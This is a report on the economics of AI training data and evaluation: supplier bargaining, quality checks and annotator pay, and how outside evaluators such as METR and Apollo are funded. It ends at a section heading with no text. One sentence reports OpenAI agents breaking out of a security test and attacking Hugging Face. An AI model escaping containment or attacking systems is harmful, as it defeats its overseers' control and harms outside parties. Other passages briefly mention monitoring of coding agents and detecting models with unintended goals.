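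Scale had moved from one group of customers to another before. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis of the market, reports that most of Scale's early revenue came from a handful of companies working on self-driving cars, including Apple, Uber and Tesla. A data supplier can therefore survive losing its largest customers if it finds another industry in time, though its specialised staff may not be able to make the same move.

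### How developers keep suppliers replaceable

Google and OpenAI could leave Scale quickly because other companies offered the same kind of work. A developer can also deliberately help create such alternatives, and Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic does this in the market for training environments. Anthropic is often a new environment company's first customer, and may offer it an exclusive contract and advice on building environments. They estimate that Anthropic works with more than a dozen such companies, and think it wants enough of them to make some environments interchangeable and cheaper.

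Start-ups with a well-known first customer also attract investors. If an investor covers its losses for a few years, a start-up can sell an environment for less than it cost to make, and the investor in effect subsidises the developer that buys it. These low prices may not last, because a start-up that keeps selling at a loss will eventually have to raise its prices or close.

Managing dozens of small suppliers is expensive in itself. To reduce the work, Anthropic apparently requires most of them to use specified sandbox frameworks, the software that isolates an environment from other systems. It has also built a platform for dealing with suppliers. A common format makes it easier for Anthropic to replace one supplier's environments with another's. If other developers require different formats, however, a supplier has to adapt its product before it can sell to them, which weakens its bargaining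 position with Anthropic.

OpenAI buys from fewer environment companies but spends more on data overall, according to Kourabi and Patel. It is building its own team to recruit experts and manage their work, which would reduce its reliance on Surge, Mercor and Handshake. It already runs contractors' data through an internal platform called Feather. xAI has hired its own "AI tutors" since it began.

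An in-house team can lower the prices a developer pays even for work it continues to buy, because it gives the developer a better alternative if negotiations fail. The team has to exist before the negotiation and be good enough that the supplier believes the developer would use it. OpenAI would still have to pay the experts, so bringing the work in-house would save at most the supplier's margin, minus the cost of its own recruiters and managers.

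Besides the margin, developers' reasons for bringing work in-house include keeping training priorities confidential and using their own expertise, for example in AI research. Barber and Denain list these reasons in a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, based on information from 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers. One founder had recently seen "substantially more in-housing".

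Google has an advantage over the others because it owns Docs, Sheets, Slides and Drive. It doesn't need to buy imitations of them, and its product managers can see how hundreds of millions of people use them. Kourabi and Patel think that internal politics have slowed its use of this material. They also describe its purchasing as decentralised, with researchers on different teams choosing their own environments. Google may get environments that suit each team better this way, but it probably gives up some of the discount it could get on a single large order.

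### What environments cost

More than 35 companies had begun selling training environments by January 2026, according to Kourabi and Patel. Nearly all were at the earliest stage of venture funding, had fewer than 20 employees and focused on one to three customers. A company with two customers that each provide half its revenue loses that half when one leaves, so this part of the market probably has the suppliers most dependent on individual customers.

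Bespoke Labs, one of the better-funded companies in this group, raised $40 million from investors including Wing VC and people who work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). Such personal investments differ from Meta's purchase of half of Scale, but they give people at the buying companies an interest in a supplier's success.

Buyers pay for an environment, for the tasks that a model performs in it, or for a supply of both over several months. Prices vary with the complexity of the environment. A simple one might be a copy of a food-delivery website. A more realistic one might combine a messaging program, a browser and a code editor, so that a colleague can message the model halfway through a task to change the request.

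| What the developer buys | Reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of an ordinary website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| Accurate copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| One task with its scoring method | Usually $200–2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Supply contract, per quarter | Often six or seven figures | Barber and Denain |

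Barber and Denain's prices come from a few anonymous people, several of whom sell environments, so the table gives only a rough idea of the range. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies to train ChatGPT Agent. At $20,000 each, 300 copies would cost $6 million. The developer pays for a website copy once and can reuse it for later models, so the supplier has to keep finding new things to sell.

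Estimates of market size differ even more than the prices. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Wing VC says Anthropic appears to be the largest buyer of coding and computer-use environments, but estimates that it pays companies in those two fields only tens of millions of dollars a year. The two figures could both be right, because the larger one was a plan under discussion and may include work by Anthropic's own staff. ForkLog reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion in 2025 on experts and environments together, rising to $8 billion by 2030.

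Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that a developer pays about four to five times as much for an environment if the supplier may not sell it to anyone else. This multiple is close to what the theory of outside options would predict. Suppose another copy costs almost nothing to deliver and five developers would each pay $100,000. A supplier that sells to all five earns $500,000, so it should refuse any exclusive offer below that amount. A start-up with only one interested developer loses no other sales by promising exclusivity, and may have to include it in the ordinary price.

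Exclusive environments may instead cost more because developers ask for exclusivity mainly on the best ones, which would be expensive anyway, or because developers value secrecy. Most start-ups sell under exclusive contracts, according to Kourabi and Patel. Such a contract can fund a new company's first product, but it also prevents the company from reducing its dependence on that customer by selling the same product to a second one.

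### Why some suppliers can bargain

A developer cannot easily replace a supplier if the alternatives are poor, and a market with 35 sellers may contain only a few that a developer would trust with an urgent order. Dataconomy reports that Sherwin Wu of OpenAI has spoken of a shortage of start-ups that can keep up with the leading developers' needs. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees had seen many copied websites that were too buggy to be useful, and one founder's company could have earned more if it had been able to produce more tasks of the required quality.

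The scarce resource seems to be the ability to organise experts. Another founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts "isn't that hard", but that managing them and controlling the quality of their work is hard. Large data companies such as Mercor and Surge can staff a project faster than a developer could hire people for it. This gives them some bargaining power, particularly when a training run is about to start, but it does not necessarily help the individual doctors and lawyers they recruit.

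Developers may also care more about a task's quality than its price, because the price is small compared with the cost of the computing used to train on it. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that computing cost. If a model attempts a task 64 times, produces 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on each attempt, and costs $15 per million tokens, one training run uses $480 of computing on that task. Five runs use $2,400. By this estimate, a task bought for $1,000 costs $3,400 in total, and a 20 per cent increase in the supplier's price adds about 6 per cent to that total. Mechanize sells training tasks and benefits from this argument, and the result depends heavily on the assumed length and number of attempts. The reasoning is still sound if a bad task wastes the computing spent on it.

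Halluminate, a San Francisco company with nine employees, shows how well a small supplier can do. It builds simulated financial work, such as revising a contract from a set of 160 files while the terms of the deal change. Its chief executive, Jerry Wu, told reporters that it was profitable and had annualised revenue of more than $50 million, calculated from work delivered and paid for. That is over $5 million per employee. He also said, according to Inc. Russia, that four of the five large American developers of closed models were paying customers. If these claims are accurate, Halluminate could probably refuse a poor offer from any one of them. It still depends on very few customers by choice, because Wu prefers to deepen the company's knowledge of finance before selling to other businesses.

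Cash also gives a supplier bargaining power, because a supplier that can wait several months for a better contract doesn't have to accept the first offer. Mercor has its new $750 million, and Surge has been profitable from the start, according to TBPN Digest. Contrary Research's *Surge AI* adds that Surge has contracts with a majority of the most valuable frontier developers. A start-up with ten employees and one exclusive customer is in a much weaker position, even though it sells environments to the same group of buyers.

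Suppliers can also sell to Chinese developers. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes report that the six largest spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies. It adds that nobody has published a separate estimate for environments. The $500 million is less than Mercor alone billed in the first half of 2026, but it is enough to matter to several suppliers. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* identifies at least nine American companies that sell data to Chinese developers.

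Suppliers vary in how much they depend on Chinese customers. Forbes put China's share of Mercor's revenue at 2 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. AfterQuery, a smaller American supplier, reportedly gets half of its annual revenue of about $100 million from Chinese customers. This makes it less exposed to decisions by OpenAI or Anthropic, but if the United States restricted sales to China, AfterQuery could lose half its revenue and would have to negotiate with American developers from a much weaker position. ChinaTalk argues that the trade should worry policymakers, because environments for coding and biology could improve a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks or design dangerous organisms. According to Kourabi and Patel, Chinese investors are trying to set up local suppliers that would charge less.

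Sales to competitors can also deter existing customers. ChinaTalk describes Chinese developers buying the same environments as Anthropic and OpenAI because another company has already paid to find out that they work. An exclusive contract prevents the sale of an identical copy, but the supplier can still avoid its earlier mistakes when it builds something similar for the next customer. Surge's website advertises that the experts behind its work for leading developers also build its environments. A developer that pays for confidentiality may object to this for the same reason Google objected to Meta's stake in Scale.

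Suppliers have a reason to sell each new environment to as many customers as possible soon after finishing it. An environment loses value once models can do its tasks reliably, and ChinaTalk expects that developers will increasingly be able to have a model such as GPT-6 Astra build environments instead of buying them. Wu estimates that Halluminate must roughly double the complexity of its environments every six to eight months to keep them useful for the best models.

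## How developers check the data they buy, and what this does to quality and pay

Suppose a developer orders 1,000 medical questions from a data supplier. For each one, a doctor writes an ideal answer and a rubric, which is a list of points for grading a model's answers. Before paying, the developer wants to know whether the doctors did good work. It can check at several stages, but each check misses some kinds of mistake.

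### One batch, from instructions to payment

The developer first writes instructions. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) describes a Mercor project in which several hundred people wrote example questions, ideal answers and detailed grading criteria. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed the result. Managers referred to the buyer only as "the client" and did not explain what the data was for. This secrecy protects the developer's plans, but workers who don't know what the data is for can't point out that the instructions don't suit that purpose.

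A developer can ask for a small pilot before placing the full order. Miceli and colleagues observed one in Buenos Aires for *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020). A large company had given the same trial project to several data annotation firms and planned to hire the best team. The annotators had to count and classify vehicles in a video of a petrol station, and they soon had to decide whether an SUV is a car and whether ambulances need their own category. A pilot exposes such gaps in the instructions before the buyer has paid for thousands of labels.

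A pilot is a weaker guide to the quality of the full order, because a supplier can put its best people on the pilot. *Signaling in Data Markets via Free Samples* (2026) models a buyer who estimates each seller's quality from how widely its free samples scatter. In the model, a seller's quality is the same in the sample and the sale, so it doesn't cover suppliers who staff the pilot better than the full order. The buyer also can't use scatter to detect a mistake that all the samples share.

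During the main work, the developer or supplier can mix in tasks with known answers. Suppose each doctor completes 20 of them without knowing which they are, and passes with at most one mistake. A doctor who gets 2 per cent of tasks wrong passes about 94 per cent of the time, and one who gets 10 per cent wrong passes 39 per cent of the time. More hidden tasks would separate the two doctors better, but the developer pays for each one without getting new data. Hidden tasks catch guessing and carelessness, but miss mistakes on harder questions for which nobody has written an answer key. If the key is wrong, they also penalise the doctors who are right.

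Two doctors can also grade the same answers independently. Suppose they mark 100 model answers about drug interactions as safe or unsafe. The instructions leave out a recently discovered interaction, so both doctors mark the same 10 dangerous answers as safe. Each doctor also makes 5 careless mistakes, all on different answers, so they agree on 90 of the 100. If the developer keeps only those 90, it removes every careless mistake but none of the shared ones, and about 11 per cent of the labels it keeps are wrong.

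Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If each doctor marks 69 of the 100 answers as safe, two people guessing in those proportions would agree on about 57 per cent of the 100. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.57)/(1 − 0.57), or about 0.77. Many buyers would accept that figure, but it doesn't measure whether the doctors are right. A third doctor with the same instructions would probably repeat the 10 shared mistakes.

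Workers who secretly use AI cause a similar problem, because two people who paste a question into the same chatbot will often agree. Mercor makes contractors install time-tracking software, partly to stop them from using AI to critique AI. A spokeswoman acknowledged in Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* that some had used it this way. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) reports that several contractors who reviewed ChatGPT prompts lost their jobs for using AI. The agencies involved manage more than 10,000 contractors and audit them for such shortcuts.

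A senior doctor who reviews the finished work can catch mistakes that everyone else shares, if he or she knows more than the instructions contain. But reviewing enough of the work to find rare mistakes is expensive. If 10 of the 1,000 rubrics contain a dangerous mistake, a reviewer who reads 50 at random has only a 40 per cent chance of seeing any of them. The quality analyst in the petrol station project expected the client to refuse to pay for cross-checking. To save time, the team had each annotator count one type of vehicle, which left too few people to check the counts. Some large clients do pay for more checking. They give the same dataset to several firms and compare the results, or hire consultants to evaluate the firms.

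Finally, the developer accepts the batch, sends some of it back or refuses it. It may first train a model on the data, which shows whether the batch is useful but not which rubrics are wrong. A worker whose work is refused can lose later work as well as the payment. *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (Dube, Jacobs and colleagues, 2018) explains that buyers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, could exclude workers whose earlier work other buyers had rejected too often.

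### Paying for what the checks measure

Workers respond to how a developer ties pay to its checks. Suppose a doctor earns $20 for each graded answer. Careful grading takes 12 minutes and quick grading takes 4, so a careful doctor earns $100 an hour and a quick one earns $300. If both can pass the known-answer tasks, doctors can earn an extra $200 an hour by grading carelessly.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out when such bonuses do more harm than good. In their model, a worker receives a fixed amount plus a bonus for measured performance. If the tasks do not compete for the worker's effort and the measurement errors are unrelated, the best bonus rate for task i is

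αᵢ = Bᵢ / (1 + r × Cᵢᵢ × σᵢ²)

Here Bᵢ is the value to the buyer of a little more effort on the task, r is the worker's dislike of risk, Cᵢᵢ measures how quickly extra effort becomes more burdensome to the worker, and σᵢ² is the noise in the measurement. The bonus should be smaller when the measurement is noisy, because noise makes the worker's income depend partly on luck.

The answer changes when tasks compete for the same hours. A worker shifts time to whichever task pays more for the next hour, and will do both only if they pay equally. If the buyer can't measure thoroughness, an extra hour spent on it earns nothing, so an extra hour spent on speed must also earn nothing if the worker is to do both. When thoroughness is essential, the best contract in the model is therefore a fixed wage with no bonus, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. This result assumes the worker will put in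 some effort for the fixed wage, which may be unrealistic for a contractor working at home without a supervisor.

The firm that Miceli and colleagues visited in Sofia paid its freelance annotators per picture and sometimes per annotation. One project required them to outline damage to cars, which was slow work, and several annotators complained that the deadlines were difficult to meet. Under these terms, an annotator earns more per hour by drawing rough outlines than precise ones, unless somebody sends them back. The project manager reviewed the outlines every day and, when dissatisfied, called the annotators into the office to work with him.

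A bonus for agreement rewards a worker for choosing the label that others will probably choose. In the drug example, a specialist who knew about the new interaction would lose money by marking those 10 answers correctly. Similarly, if a supplier earns more when its ideal answers score well on a rubric, its doctors will make sure to mention every point on the list, but may spend less time considering whether the advice as a whole is safe. Holmstrom and Milgrom make the same argument about paying teachers by test results, which can lead them to focus on the basic skills that the test covers and put less effort into teaching curiosity and writing.

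They also suggest that a buyer unable to measure performance well can restrict what else the worker does instead of offering a bonus. Mercor's time-tracking software is an example, since it limits what contractors can do during paid hours without measuring how good their rubrics are. A buyer can also give different tasks to different workers. It might pay some per page to transcribe medical notes, where mistakes are easy to find, and pay others by the hour to write rubrics. Piece rates can work for data too, but only if the quality checks are good.

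### Whose judgement the labels record

A label can pass every check and still record the client's opinion instead of the annotator's. In Sofia, one client wanted annotators to sort photos of faces by sex, age and ethnicity. The ethnicity options were Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and Afroamerican, and someone from Nigeria or Turkey fits none of them well. The project manager recalled that none of the annotators had asked him about it. They might well have agreed with each other, but the faulty list would still have made their labels unreliable.

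Miceli and colleagues did fieldwork and held 24 interviews, including some with managers of larger annotation firms and with engineers who use labelled images. Managers and annotators defined quality in much the same way, as doing what the client expects. Annotators took difficult questions to a team leader, who could pass them to a quality analyst and finally to the client. They less often settled questions by discussing them with one another. The founder of the Sofia firm said of her clients, "we usually obey everything that they say". An intern there thought that clients might prefer a firm that asked few questions.

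Most of the annotators found the labels obvious, and clear instructions made the work easier. They did not usually feel that the client was overruling them. The client often does know best what its product needs. In an earlier project, one reviewer in Buenos Aires had been sure of her interpretation until the client corrected it, and she was glad it did.

Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, place more weight on money. They studied three platforms in Venezuela and an outsourcing company in Argentina, using 210 instruction documents, 55 interviews and observation. They conclude that insecure work and economic dependence make workers obey instructions, and argue that workers with more power would help produce better data. Their methods are better suited to explaining why workers comply than to showing how much the data would improve.

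Both studies are about cheap outsourced labelling. The Buenos Aires firm paid $1.70 an hour, the legal minimum in Argentina, and the Sofia firm worked only with refugees and migrants. A developer has less reason to overrule a doctor, whom it hires for knowledge it lacks. But a doctor who needs the income and can't find out who the client is also has reasons not to argue with the instructions.

Some evidence suggests that closer involvement by buyers would help. The founder in Sofia said that labelling problems come more from different interpretations of the task than from laziness, and that her firm dealt with these differences in joint meetings. A buyer that answered questions during the work could resolve many of them. In the drug example, a developer that talked to the specialist could also correct its own instructions, but only if it was willing to hear they were wrong.

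### The verification trap

Careful inspection can also help a buyer pay less than the data is worth. *Pricing Foundational Models and Pretraining Data in Knowledge Economy* (He, Yang and Zhao, 2026) models one developer that buys existing datasets for pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Each dataset is either good or poor. The developer knows which, because it can run small training experiments. The seller has only a hint, which is more likely to be right than wrong, but not certain. Even a poor dataset is worth more than it costs the seller to prepare and hand over.

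Suppose, using invented numbers, that a good dataset is worth 160 to the developer, a poor one is worth 60, handing over either costs the seller 40, and half of all datasets are good. If the developer makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it offers 40 for both kinds. The seller can't prove that its data is good, and 40 covers its costs, so it accepts. The developer could promise to pay more for good data, but no seller would believe the promise, because the developer would save money by treating all data as poor. On average the developer pays 40 for something worth 110 and keeps the entire gain of 70. He and colleagues call the buyer's gain an information rent, and the situation a "verification trap".

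The developer still benefits when sellers set the price. If the hint is right 80 per cent of the time and each seller asks for what it expects its dataset to be worth, a seller with an encouraging hint asks for 140 and one with a discouraging hint asks for 80. At these prices the developer buys only good data, and it gains 20 on a dataset priced at 140 and 80 on one priced at 80. Only one seller in ten has good data and a discouraging hint, but the chance of finding at least one is 41 per cent with 5 sellers and 88 per cent with 20. The developer therefore benefits from having many small suppliers, even if the average quality is no higher.

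Better information for the seller reduces this gain. In the example, the developer's expected gain from a single seller falls from 16 to 9 if the hint is right 90 per cent of the time, and to zero if it is always right. This is why He and colleagues recommend independent quality certification and public testing facilities. Competition among sellers is not enough, because even if it pushes prices down to their costs, the developer still profits from knowing which datasets are better than their prices suggest, and some good but expensive sellers lose the sale.

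Better data matters most for the best models. He and colleagues assume that the computing needed to solve a share z of all tasks is (1 − z)^(−1/b) − 1, where b is data quality. Raising b from 1 to 2 then reduces the computing needed to solve half of the tasks from 1 unit to 0.41, and the computing needed to solve 99 per cent from 99 units to 9. A supplier that knows it has such data can charge a lot for it, while one that doesn't know forgoes more money than it would have when models were weaker.

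He and colleagues warn that the trap may reduce the future supply of good data. In the example, the price of 40 covers the cost of handing over a dataset but not the cost of creating it. As in the hold-up problem, a seller that foresees this won't create one. The warning goes beyond the model's formal results, which take the datasets as given. The model also has only one developer, and rivals that could run the same tests would bid up the price of good data.

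Commissioned human data differs from these datasets because the supplier often knows more than the buyer about how people made it, such as which doctors did the work, how long they took and how many corrections they needed. *Institutionalizing Trust in Data Exchange* (2026) describes the familiar danger that good sellers leave such markets and average quality falls if buyers can't recognise quality before they pay.

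Inspection protects honest suppliers. *Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (2026) studies an auction in which sellers know the quality of their data and the buyer can only estimate it from what the winner delivers. Sellers can have strong reasons to exaggerate if the buyer doesn't check the delivered data, but if it does, a seller does nearly as well as it can by slightly understating its quality and adding a small markup to its price.

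When a developer orders 1,000 medical rubrics, the supplier probably knows more about how carefully the doctors worked, and the developer probably knows more about how much the rubrics improved its model. Sharing the training results would help the supplier do better next time, but it would also help the supplier ask for a higher price.

### Pay on Mechanical Turk

If developers drive down what they pay suppliers, the effect on workers depends partly on how readily workers leave when pay falls. Dube and colleagues estimated this responsiveness, known as the labor supply elasticity, for individual buyers on Mechanical Turk. They collected data on more than 700,000 batches of tasks posted between 2014 and 2017 and measured how quickly each batch disappeared from the site. If higher pay attracts many more workers, well-paid batches should disappear much faster.

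Comparing pay and completion time directly would be misleading, since a task may pay more because it is unpleasant. The researchers used machine learning to predict both from each task's description, size, time limit and other features. They then tested whether tasks that paid more than predicted were also completed sooner than predicted. A 10 per cent increase in pay shortened the time by only about 0.8 per cent, which implies an elasticity of 0.08.

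They also reanalysed five experiments that had varied pay at random. In three of these, the experimenters recruited workers with a simple task, then split them into groups and offered each group the next task at a different rate of pay. In one, workers were offered 3, 4 or 5 cents to classify a product review. Of the 600 people in each group, 357 accepted at 3 cents, 351 at 4 cents and 371 at 5 cents. Raising the pay by two thirds therefore increased acceptance only from 59.5 to 61.8 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. The combined elasticity for the three experiments was 0.06. In the other two experiments, the experimenters tested whether people who had already done some work would do more for a bonus. The weighted average elasticity for all five was 0.14.

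With an elasticity of 0.14, the single-buyer formula gives a markdown of about 714 per cent, so a worker would receive $1 for work worth $8.14. Using their own formula, Dube and colleagues calculate that workers received less than 20 per cent of the value of their work, assuming that buyers fully used their power. The published version of the study (Dube, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) also estimates elasticities of around 0.1.

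A small number of buyers posted most of the tasks, but Dube and colleagues doubt that this explains the result. They think it more likely that workers prefer different tasks and have trouble comparing them, since the site did not let them sort tasks by actual hourly pay.

### Experts and the risk of cancellation

These estimates may be far too low for scarce experts. Recruiters now advertise $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), and Mint reports rates of up to $250 for dermatologists. An hourly rate is easy to compare with other offers, and a lawyer with a busy practice can turn down a poor offer. Recruiters can also offer different rates to different people, which buyers on Mechanical Turk had little ability to do.

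Experts do not always have good alternatives, though. The Mercor worker at the centre of 凤凰网's article, who goes by Katya, has a graduate education and had been a journalist before she moved into content marketing and lost that work to AI. She was unemployed and looking for somewhere to live when she joined a Mercor project, after seeing an advertisement for writing work at $45 an hour or more. Another of Mint's examples is a car journalist laid off after more than 20 years in the same job. People in their position may accept a pay cut that a practising dermatologist would refuse.

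Katya's project stopped two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor said it was cancelled. She had counted on the income for a deposit on a flat. Mercor soon offered her another project. The introductory meeting was on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed the contract. She accepted because she worried that this project might also be cancelled, and she worked until she had to sleep. The client could change its plans at short notice, and much of the resulting loss fell on Katya.

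Cancellations like this can also harm the quality of the data. High pay discourages cheating because a contractor who gets caught loses a good job. Suppose a contractor earns $150 an hour and could earn $100 elsewhere. Secretly using AI would save them effort worth $500 but carry a 10 per cent chance of dismissal. Dismissal would lose them $50 for each remaining hour of work, so they are better off being honest only if they expect more than 100 further hours on the project (10 per cent of 100 × $50 is $500). A contractor who has seen one project disappear after two days has little reason to expect that many, so the same hourly rate deters less cheating and the developer has to spend more on checking the work.

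## Who supplies outside evaluation and who pays for it

A model's system card usually lists the tests run before its release. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, traces every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that performed it, and then to that organisation's funders. Developers performed 68 per cent of the 519 evaluations themselves. Outsiders performed the other 166 or so, roughly two for each system card, and the same outsiders evaluated models for one developer after another.

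The same few foundations, companies and governments provide much of the funding for outside evaluators, and some evaluators are funded by a developer they help to assess. Funding is significantly more concentrated than it would be if chance alone decided who funded whom. Some of this concentration would appear in almost any field, because foundations that give away more money support more organisations. It is therefore not evidence that funders coordinate or influence findings.

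The study can only map the ties that evaluators and funders disclose. Foundations often publish their grants, while a contract between an evaluator and a developer may stay private, so developers' share of the money could be larger than it looks. Developers also choose which tests to cite in a system card. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* drew more widely, on 186 release reports from developers and 248 third-party sources, to examine subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental costs. It found that developers' reporting on these subjects was sparse and often superficial. A count based on system cards misses much of what outsiders study, particularly on subjects where developers report little.

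Private evaluators have little bargaining power, although a specialised service with few sellers would normally be expensive. Brundage and colleagues give four examples, METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and note that such groups often focus on particular risks. A developer that wants an outside opinion on biology may have only one or two serious candidates, but it can run the test itself, as developers usually do, or skip it. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) quotes Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024, as saying that nobody forces developers to work with outside experts: "They kind of write their own rules."

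### How evaluators earn their living

METR is funded mainly by donations, along with a small contract with the European AI Office. The supporters it names include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and the British government's AI Security Institute. METR has not accepted money from AI companies, and it takes no compensation for assessing their risks. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a contractor to investigate, and METR says it was not paid for this work.

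In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which republishes a CNBC report. The two figures are not directly comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years, while the $13.6 million is one year's contributions. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* doubles the $71 million to an annual rate of $142 million, which would be right only if donors kept making new commitments at the same pace.

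One decision by a large donor can change an evaluator's budget for years. In October 2024, the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropists based at the conference organisation TED, committed about $38 million to Project Canary, in which METR and the research institute RAND were to test each new generation of frontier models for dangerous capabilities. RAND (2024) expected the shared methods to make it much easier for new evaluators to start. METR's share was about $17 million, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). That is more than METR's total reported contributions for 2024, so some of the money must have arrived in other years.

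METR has tightened its rules on donors. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, an earlier set of posts, METR's founder and chief executive was open to gifts from developers' employees if they were not senior decision-makers and provided less than half of METR's funding. METR now refuses donations made or directed by frontier developers' employees. Many of these employees own shares in their company, so a large donor among them could lose money if an evaluation went badly for the company.

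Apollo Research, by contrast, announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. Apollo Research (2026) explains that demand for its evaluations was growing quickly and would be hard to meet as a non-profit. In 2023, *Announcing Apollo Research* had reported a $1.4 million gap in its first-year budget and salaries below the competitive level. Apollo's founders wrote at the time that its legal form would depend partly on how much philanthropic money was available. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* records an early grant. Philanthropy still covers part of the research, while venture investors are paying for a new product team that is building software to monitor AI coding agents.

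The product creates a new conflict of interest, because Apollo is offering it first to companies at the frontier of building or using AI agents, which may well include the developers whose models it evaluates. A developer that bought monitoring software for thousands of engineers could be worth more to Apollo than several years of evaluations. To protect its mission, Apollo has reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put the mission first. Daniel Kokotajlo, who has criticised developers' power over evaluators, holds the third seat. The board has three members for now, so the other two can outvote him unless his seat carries a veto.

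Vals AI, a for-profit start-up, builds benchmarks for industry-specific tasks. It grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Its investors will eventually want a return, which could come from banks and law firms choosing between models. Vals might therefore depend less on developers than an evaluator of unreleased models does.

Anthropic has announced that it will pay Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, to test its safeguards from inside the company. This is an auditee-pays arrangement, in which the examined company chooses and pays its examiner. Anthropic cited the urgency of the work and said that pooled or government money should fund it in the long term. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor with an unfavourable report has to ask, "Is my business going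 to dry up?" A firm of Accenture's size could easily survive losing one evaluation contract, but it may have other business with the same developer to protect.

Taxpayers fund government institutes, so they don't need fees from developers, but money alone doesn't let them run tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines three joint exercises by an international network of ten such institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's staff moved from annotating data to designing tasks on fraud and phishing, but the published reports don't document these staff running any tests themselves.

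### Payment in tokens

METR refuses developers' money but accepts free use of their models, which it calls "significant free tokens". Most of the large American developers provide this. OpenAI treats it as compensation. METR does not count it as funding but does disclose it, and Barnes lists it among METR's conflicting incentives.

Running a model can be expensive for an evaluator. If it ran a model 20 times on each of 500 tasks, and each attempt used 2 million tokens, the 20 billion tokens would cost $300,000 at $15 per million. A developer that wants the test has an obvious reason to waive that bill. Several developers also let METR use their models for research outside evaluations, and METR could lose that access after an unwelcome report on something else.

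Adan and colleagues say an evaluator controls a resource if it holds the resource for the whole funded period and the provider can't withdraw it at will. By that standard, a philanthropic grant gives the evaluator control, while a provider's credits give it only partial control. Among the twelve African evaluation projects they studied, any that designed its own tests but lacked control of the infrastructure had at most partial independence.

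### Why there are so few evaluators

Barnes once wrote that fundraising limited METR's hiring, partly because AI companies were offering such high pay. METR has since raised far more, but Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that she told Business Insider it was still struggling to find enough researchers. If the supply of qualified people hardly responds to pay, new donations will raise salaries more than they increase the number of tests. Many qualified people gained their experience at AI developers. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that METR's staff includes former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

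Embedding researchers with AI developers can take up a large share of an evaluator's staff. Anthropic has given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* (UA.News, relaying a TechCrunch report). METR's website lists 27 technical staff, so teams of six at four developers would take 24 of them.

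Evaluators also need security good enough for a developer to trust them with an unreleased model. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename, so a researcher who gets stuck can't simply ask a colleague on another project for help. METR (2026) reports two attacks on its systems, including one in March in which intruders stole a key for using public models. It hired consultants to investigate and believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive.

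Good tests are becoming more expensive because models already pass many of the old ones. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, described one request to Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). It was for a harder version of a well-known cybersecurity test, in which the model would have to find and exploit serious software flaws that nobody has published. EquiStamp would need to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, on a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million, before the cost of running the test. One developer suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead.

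An evaluator with a good test may not have time to run it. Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks, and they often share a single connection to the model, which limits how much each can use it. In the earlier example, the full test needed 20 billion tokens. If four evaluators equally share a connection that allows 100 million tokens an hour, each can use 3 billion in five days of continuous running, or 15 per cent of what the test needs.

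Demand is also irregular, because most tests happen just before a launch. Suppose an evaluator employs ten researchers at a total cost of $3 million a year, and four developers each request three five-day tests a year. To cover its costs from those 12 tests alone, the evaluator has to charge $250,000 for each, although five days of the whole team's time costs about $65,000. If two developers launch in the same week, it has to refuse one or divide its staff. The team can do research between tests, but that also needs funding. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) favours periodic risk assessments of a whole company over assessments tied to one model's release, mainly as a better way to detect models with goals their developers did not intend. Periodic work would also make an evaluator's income steadier.

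### One supplier's mistake at three developers

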